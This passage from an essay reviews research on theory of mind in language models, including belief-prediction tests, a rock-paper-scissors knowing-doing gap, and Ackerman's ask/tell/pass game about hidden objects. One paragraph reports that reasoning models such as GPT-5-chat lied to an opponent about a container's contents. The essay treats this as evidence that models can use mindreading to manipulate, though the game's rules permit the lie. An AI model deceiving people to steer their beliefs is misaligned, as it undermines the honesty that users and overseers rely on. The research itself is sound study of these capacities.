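The last three, which are reasoning models, did better overall, but GPT-5 still predicted the wrong behaviour in more than a third of the stories. GPT-4o almost always answered that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but then usually judged her purchase unreasonable.

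The wording of the third question may explain some of this. Buying mouldy chips is in one sense a bad choice even if the buyer doesn't know about the mould, and a model could be answering in that sense. The second question is less open to this misreading. Gu and colleagues also report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. Asking models in general terms to consider everyone's mental state barely helped. Reminding models of their own answers to the awareness question raised GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5% to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. With the same reminder, Claude's judgement score rose to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2%.

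These models could evidently predict what an unaware shopper would do once the prompt stated that she was unaware. This fits GPT-4o's answers about John and the fruit, where the prompt stated his beliefs and the model mostly used them. Without such a statement, whatever produced the answer about Mary's awareness had too little influence on the prediction of her behavior. By the Evans-Davies criterion, that counts against a single internal state behind both answers. When the statement is included, the words in the prompt connect her awareness to the prediction instead.

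Letting GPT-4o reason step by step raised its behaviour score only to 62.8%, and one of its failures shows why. In the story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o considered what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, and concluded that he would keep his distance and alert animal control. That would be a sensible response to the danger, but GPT-4o's reasoning didn't address whether he could know about the snake.

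### Predicting a player and beating one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that predicting another agent and adapting to that agent are different abilities in a language model, even if they usually go together in people. They call the first *literal* theory of mind and the second *functional* theory of mind. Their main example is a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move, such as rock. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measure how well a model adapts by its regret:

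regret per round = (points from the best possible play − points the model earned) ÷ number of rounds

Always answering rock with paper earns 1 point a round and so has a regret of 0. Choosing at random earns nothing on average and has a regret of 1. Meta's Llama 2, in its version with 70 billion weights, predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97. If it had simply played the winning reply to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. (Random play is a safe choice against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit it, but it wastes everything there is to learn about this one.)

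Putting predictions into the prompt did not solve the problem. Even when the prompt included the opponent's actual next move, the newer Llama 3's regret was 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned by trial and error without knowing the payoffs in advance. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem. Its regret was only 0.07, but it predicted 64% of the opponent's moves and would have done far worse if it had acted on those predictions.

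*Agentic Large Language Models* calls this a "Knowing-Doing Gap" and takes it to mean that models do not reason in self-consistent ways. The results support that conclusion, but they reveal little about theory of mind in the sense that matters to theory-theory. A player can predict rock after fifty rocks without the concept of belief, and the simple program predicted 97.4% of moves by counting. Choosing paper once you know rock is coming doesn't require mindreading either. Riemer and colleagues use "theory of mind" for a capability and say explicitly that it need not involve a model of anyone's mental states. Testing whether models use the beliefs they attribute requires a game in which the right move depends on what somebody believes.

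### Ask, tell or pass

Ackerman (2026) devised such a game in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are their opponents. The players start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. They put objects into the containers, move them around, and enter and leave the room. Players in the room know everything that happens there, while players outside learn only who enters and leaves.

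At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point, but describing what B believes earns nothing. Before the player answers, the model can *ask* someone what is in a container, *tell* someone what is in it, or *pass*. Asking and telling each carry a half-point penalty, so the model should do either only when the information will change an answer.

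Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. If B has to name what is in the bag, he will wrongly answer "apple". Telling him about the ball loses half a point but earns a whole one. If nobody had touched the bag, telling him what was in it would lose half a point and earn nothing.

Ackerman built four tasks from such scenarios:

| Task | When the model should pay | When it should pass |
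|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | The model must answer, and it left while others stayed: ask B | The model stayed in the room |
| Teammate's knowledge | B must answer and missed a change: tell B | B stayed in the room |
| True or false belief | B must answer and missed a change: tell B | B left, but what he believes is true |
| Teammate or opponent | The model or B lacks information that the other has: ask or tell B | An opponent must answer (a lie also counts as right) |

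Ackerman tested each model on 26 scenarios, ten times each with different objects. In each task, a model that always paid or always passed would score 50%. Ackerman also searched four public collections of training text for twelve distinctive phrases from the game and found that most were rare or absent, so the models' training data is unlikely to contain many stories worded like these.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Some had to choose their action in a single pass through the network's layers, while others could write out their reasoning first. He also recruited ten people through online groups about AI alignment to play the same scenarios, and they did well on all four tasks. He acknowledges that they were probably more attentive than most people, and uses their results only to show that the tasks are clear and possible.

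### Older models and newer ones

Ackerman reports that models older than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, did no better than chance on any task when they had to answer at once, and that the most recent ones matched people at modelling others. His detailed tables show a less tidy picture. They cover seven of the more capable models, all answering at once (percentages of correct actions):

| Model | Self-knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | True or false belief | Teammate or opponent |
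|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50 | 98 | 98 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 98 | 60 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 87 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 77 | 53 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 92 | 57 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 90 | 63 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60 | 83 | 58 | 54 |

GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, did well on one task, and not every recent model succeeded at modelling others. Six of the seven did well on the task about a teammate's knowledge but scored fairly close to chance when they had to distinguish a true belief from a false one.

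The simple rule of telling B whenever he is out of the room would produce much the same pattern. In the teammate's-knowledge task, B is outside exactly when he needs help, so the rule is always right. In the true-or-false-belief task, he is always outside, so the rule is right half the time. The rule closely resembles the one that Fabricius attributes to young children. Only GPT-5.2-chat clearly did better than the rule, scoring 98% on both tasks, which is good evidence that it distinguished what B believed from whether he was present.

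In one scenario, C puts an orange in the bag, B leaves, and then C leaves. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning first, it paid to tell B about the orange. When it could reason first, it wrote that B had been there when C put the orange in, and passed. Across the models that Ackerman tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning helped most with withholding unnecessary information, and the best reasoning models were nearly perfect on all four tasks.

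Reasoning models also lied more readily. In one scenario, C correctly believed that the bag held an apple and had to answer for the other team. GPT-5-chat passed when it answered at once, but after reasoning it told C that the bag held a brick. Tiehen had argued that a system with a theory of mind would use it to manipulate people, and that the evidence of such manipulation was weak. A lie told because of its effect on C's answer is the kind of evidence he asked for, although the game's rules permit and reward lying.

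### Naming a belief and acting on it

To find out why models failed, Ackerman kept the scenarios but asked six of these models direct questions. The models were right 95.0% of the time about whether B knew for certain what the container held, and 99.7% of the time about what B believed when his belief was false. The second question was scored only on false beliefs, so a model could succeed by always naming the object B saw first. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 plainly had information about B that it did not use well when it chose an action.

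In a second control, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The seven models' average score on true and false beliefs rose from 64% to 97%. Reminding GPT-4o that Mary was unaware of the mould had a similar effect. In both experiments, many models could act on a belief, or predict from it, once the text stated it.

The seven weakest models still available had a different problem. They answered direct questions about B's knowledge correctly 86% of the time, but chose the right action in only 44% of the corresponding scenarios. Listing everyone's beliefs raised this only to 52%. The models could usually attribute a belief but often failed to work out what to do about it. Choosing an action requires planning as well as mindreading, so their failure in the game is poor evidence that they lack a theory of belief.

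### When the model is the one who left

In one short scenario from the self-knowledge task, C puts an apple in the box, and the model then leaves the room while the others stay. The model will have to name what is in the box. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it passed instead of asking anyone, as if it knew. After reasoning, it noted that the others could have moved things, so it asked B.

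No model that answered without reasoning first did notably better than chance on this task, and newer models were no better than older ones. Five of the seven models in the table scored exactly 50%, the same score they would get by choosing to pass every time. When models reasoned before answering, several recent ones did as well as people.

The scoring is open to question, however. If p is the probability that the apple is still in the box, passing earns p points on average, while asking a truthful teammate earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so asking is better only if the apple has probably gone. A player could realise that it might be mistaken and still sensibly pass. DeepSeek-R1 compared the payoffs in roughly this way in one of its unsuccessful attempts.

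But the payoffs cannot explain the models' answers to a direct question. When Ackerman asked the models whether they knew *for certain* what the container held, they averaged 61.5%, compared with 95.0% for the same question about B. GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 52.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 77.5%.

These two questions still differ in what the model reads, as well as in whom they are about. The prompt contains only what player A could see, so the model reads about a change that B misses but not about one that it misses itself. To recognise its own ignorance, the model has to consider an event that nobody has mentioned. That might be just as difficult when the question is about someone else, such as Carla in a story where she leaves a room and nothing else is reported. Ackerman's list of beliefs raised the average on self-knowledge from 53% to 92%, but that does not settle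 whether the difficulty is specific to self-knowledge, because the list included a reminder that things can happen while the model is out of the room, which is what the models had missed.

### More events, or more changes of belief

Ackerman also made the scenarios harder. Some had extra events that did not change what the relevant players knew or believed. Others had extra changes in knowledge or belief. For example, someone moves B's object while B is outside, which makes his belief false, and then moves it back, which makes it true again.

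Extra events had small and inconsistent effects on models that answered immediately, but extra belief changes lowered the scores of those that had modelled B successfully. Ackerman suggests that these models hold other players' beliefs in something like a working memory of limited capacity. Extra belief changes had a similar effect on reasoning models, although extra events also impaired their performance.

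This comparison is useful because it separates the length of a story from the amount of mindreading it requires. It also counts against the idea that the models were just confused by the amount of detail. But a crude rule could produce the same result without any memory limit. A model that told B the answer whenever someone had moved his object in his absence would be right if the object stayed in its new place and wrong if it came back. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by increasing the number of moves. A memory limit should make both odd and even numbers of moves gradually harder, whereas the rule should fail only on even numbers, which return the object to where B last saw it.

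### Do people know their own minds by theory?

According to theory-theory, people work out what they themselves think by using the same theory they use to infer what others think. Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, argued that adults apply this theory to themselves so expertly that they have the illusion of perceiving their own thoughts directly. Her evidence included mistakes like those that three-year-olds make about the crayon box, and the finding that children's answers about themselves and about others both change at about age four.

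In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich object that theory-theorists have not explained what evidence people use when they apply the theory to themselves. If people could rely only on their own behaviour and circumstances, nobody could sit still and report what they were thinking. Yet people who multiply 36 by 24 while thinking aloud give reports that match the steps of the calculation. Gopnik suggested that people may also vaguely detect some inner activity, a "Cartesian buzz", but Nichols and Stich cannot see how a buzz would reveal that someone wants to spend Christmas in Paris. And if people could use the mental states themselves as evidence, they would have nothing left to infer. Nichols and Stich propose instead that a separate monitoring mechanism detects one's own beliefs and desires, so an injury could damage self-knowledge but not the understanding of others, or the reverse.

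The evidence from children is also more mixed than it once seemed. Wellman and colleagues found no reliable difference between children's answers about their own past beliefs and about other people's. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, reanalysed the crayon-box task with more studies and with data from over 1,200 children. Three-year-olds did better on questions about themselves, while older children did better on questions about others. The effect is small, but hard to reconcile with a single theory that works equally well for oneself and others from the start. Sobel also cites an experiment by Paul Harris and colleagues in which two- and three-year-olds were more likely to say "I don't know" than to point out that someone else didn't know.

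Ackerman's models show the reverse of that early pattern. He compares them instead with a finding by Michael Rohwer and colleagues that children recognise a similar kind of ignorance in themselves only after the age of five.

### What a gap between self and other would mean

If the gap survives a fairer comparison, one explanation is that models don't use the same theory for themselves and others. They might track B by what he saw, but judge their own knowledge by checking whether the text contains an answer. The story about the apple does contain one, so the model would report that it knows. This would be a crude version of the monitoring mechanism that Nichols and Stich describe. Ackerman found that, among models that answered at once, scores on self-knowledge did not correlate with scores on any other task. This is weak evidence for separate processes, because no model did notably better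 than chance on the self-knowledge task. Scores in his detailed tables range from 15% to about 62%, and the differences may reflect how readily each model asks or passes more than how well it tracks its own knowledge.

Another possibility is that a model has a general theory but has learned too little about applying it to itself. Stories in its training text are mostly about other people, and a model seldom has to treat itself as a character who can leave a room and miss something. "You leave the room" is as informative as "B leaves the room", so the shortage cannot be in the scenario. If this explanation is right, giving the player a name and asking the model to advise her should remove much of the difficulty. The reasoning traces hint that it is, since models that referred to their player as "I" tended to do better than those that wrote "you", although some that used "I" very often only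 repeated that they knew.

A limit on working memory is the least likely explanation. The apple scenario has only two events and one change in what the model knows, and GPT-5.2-chat handled more complicated scenarios about B almost perfectly. Extra changes of belief also showed no effect on reasoning models' performance on the self-knowledge task. Ackerman takes this as inconclusive evidence that they solve the task without keeping a running record of mental states.

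Writing out the reasoning does help, but it changes what success is evidence of, because a tacit theory operates through internal states. When GPT-5 writes that the others stayed in the room and could have moved the apple, it puts the principle of Ignorance into words that it can then use like any other text. This is closer to a student working through the four principles on paper than to a five-year-old who just answers. The method is also not always reliable. In several nearly identical scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 considered that someone might have moved the object after the model left. In one it asked B, and in others it decided that nothing had happened because the story had not mentioned a move.
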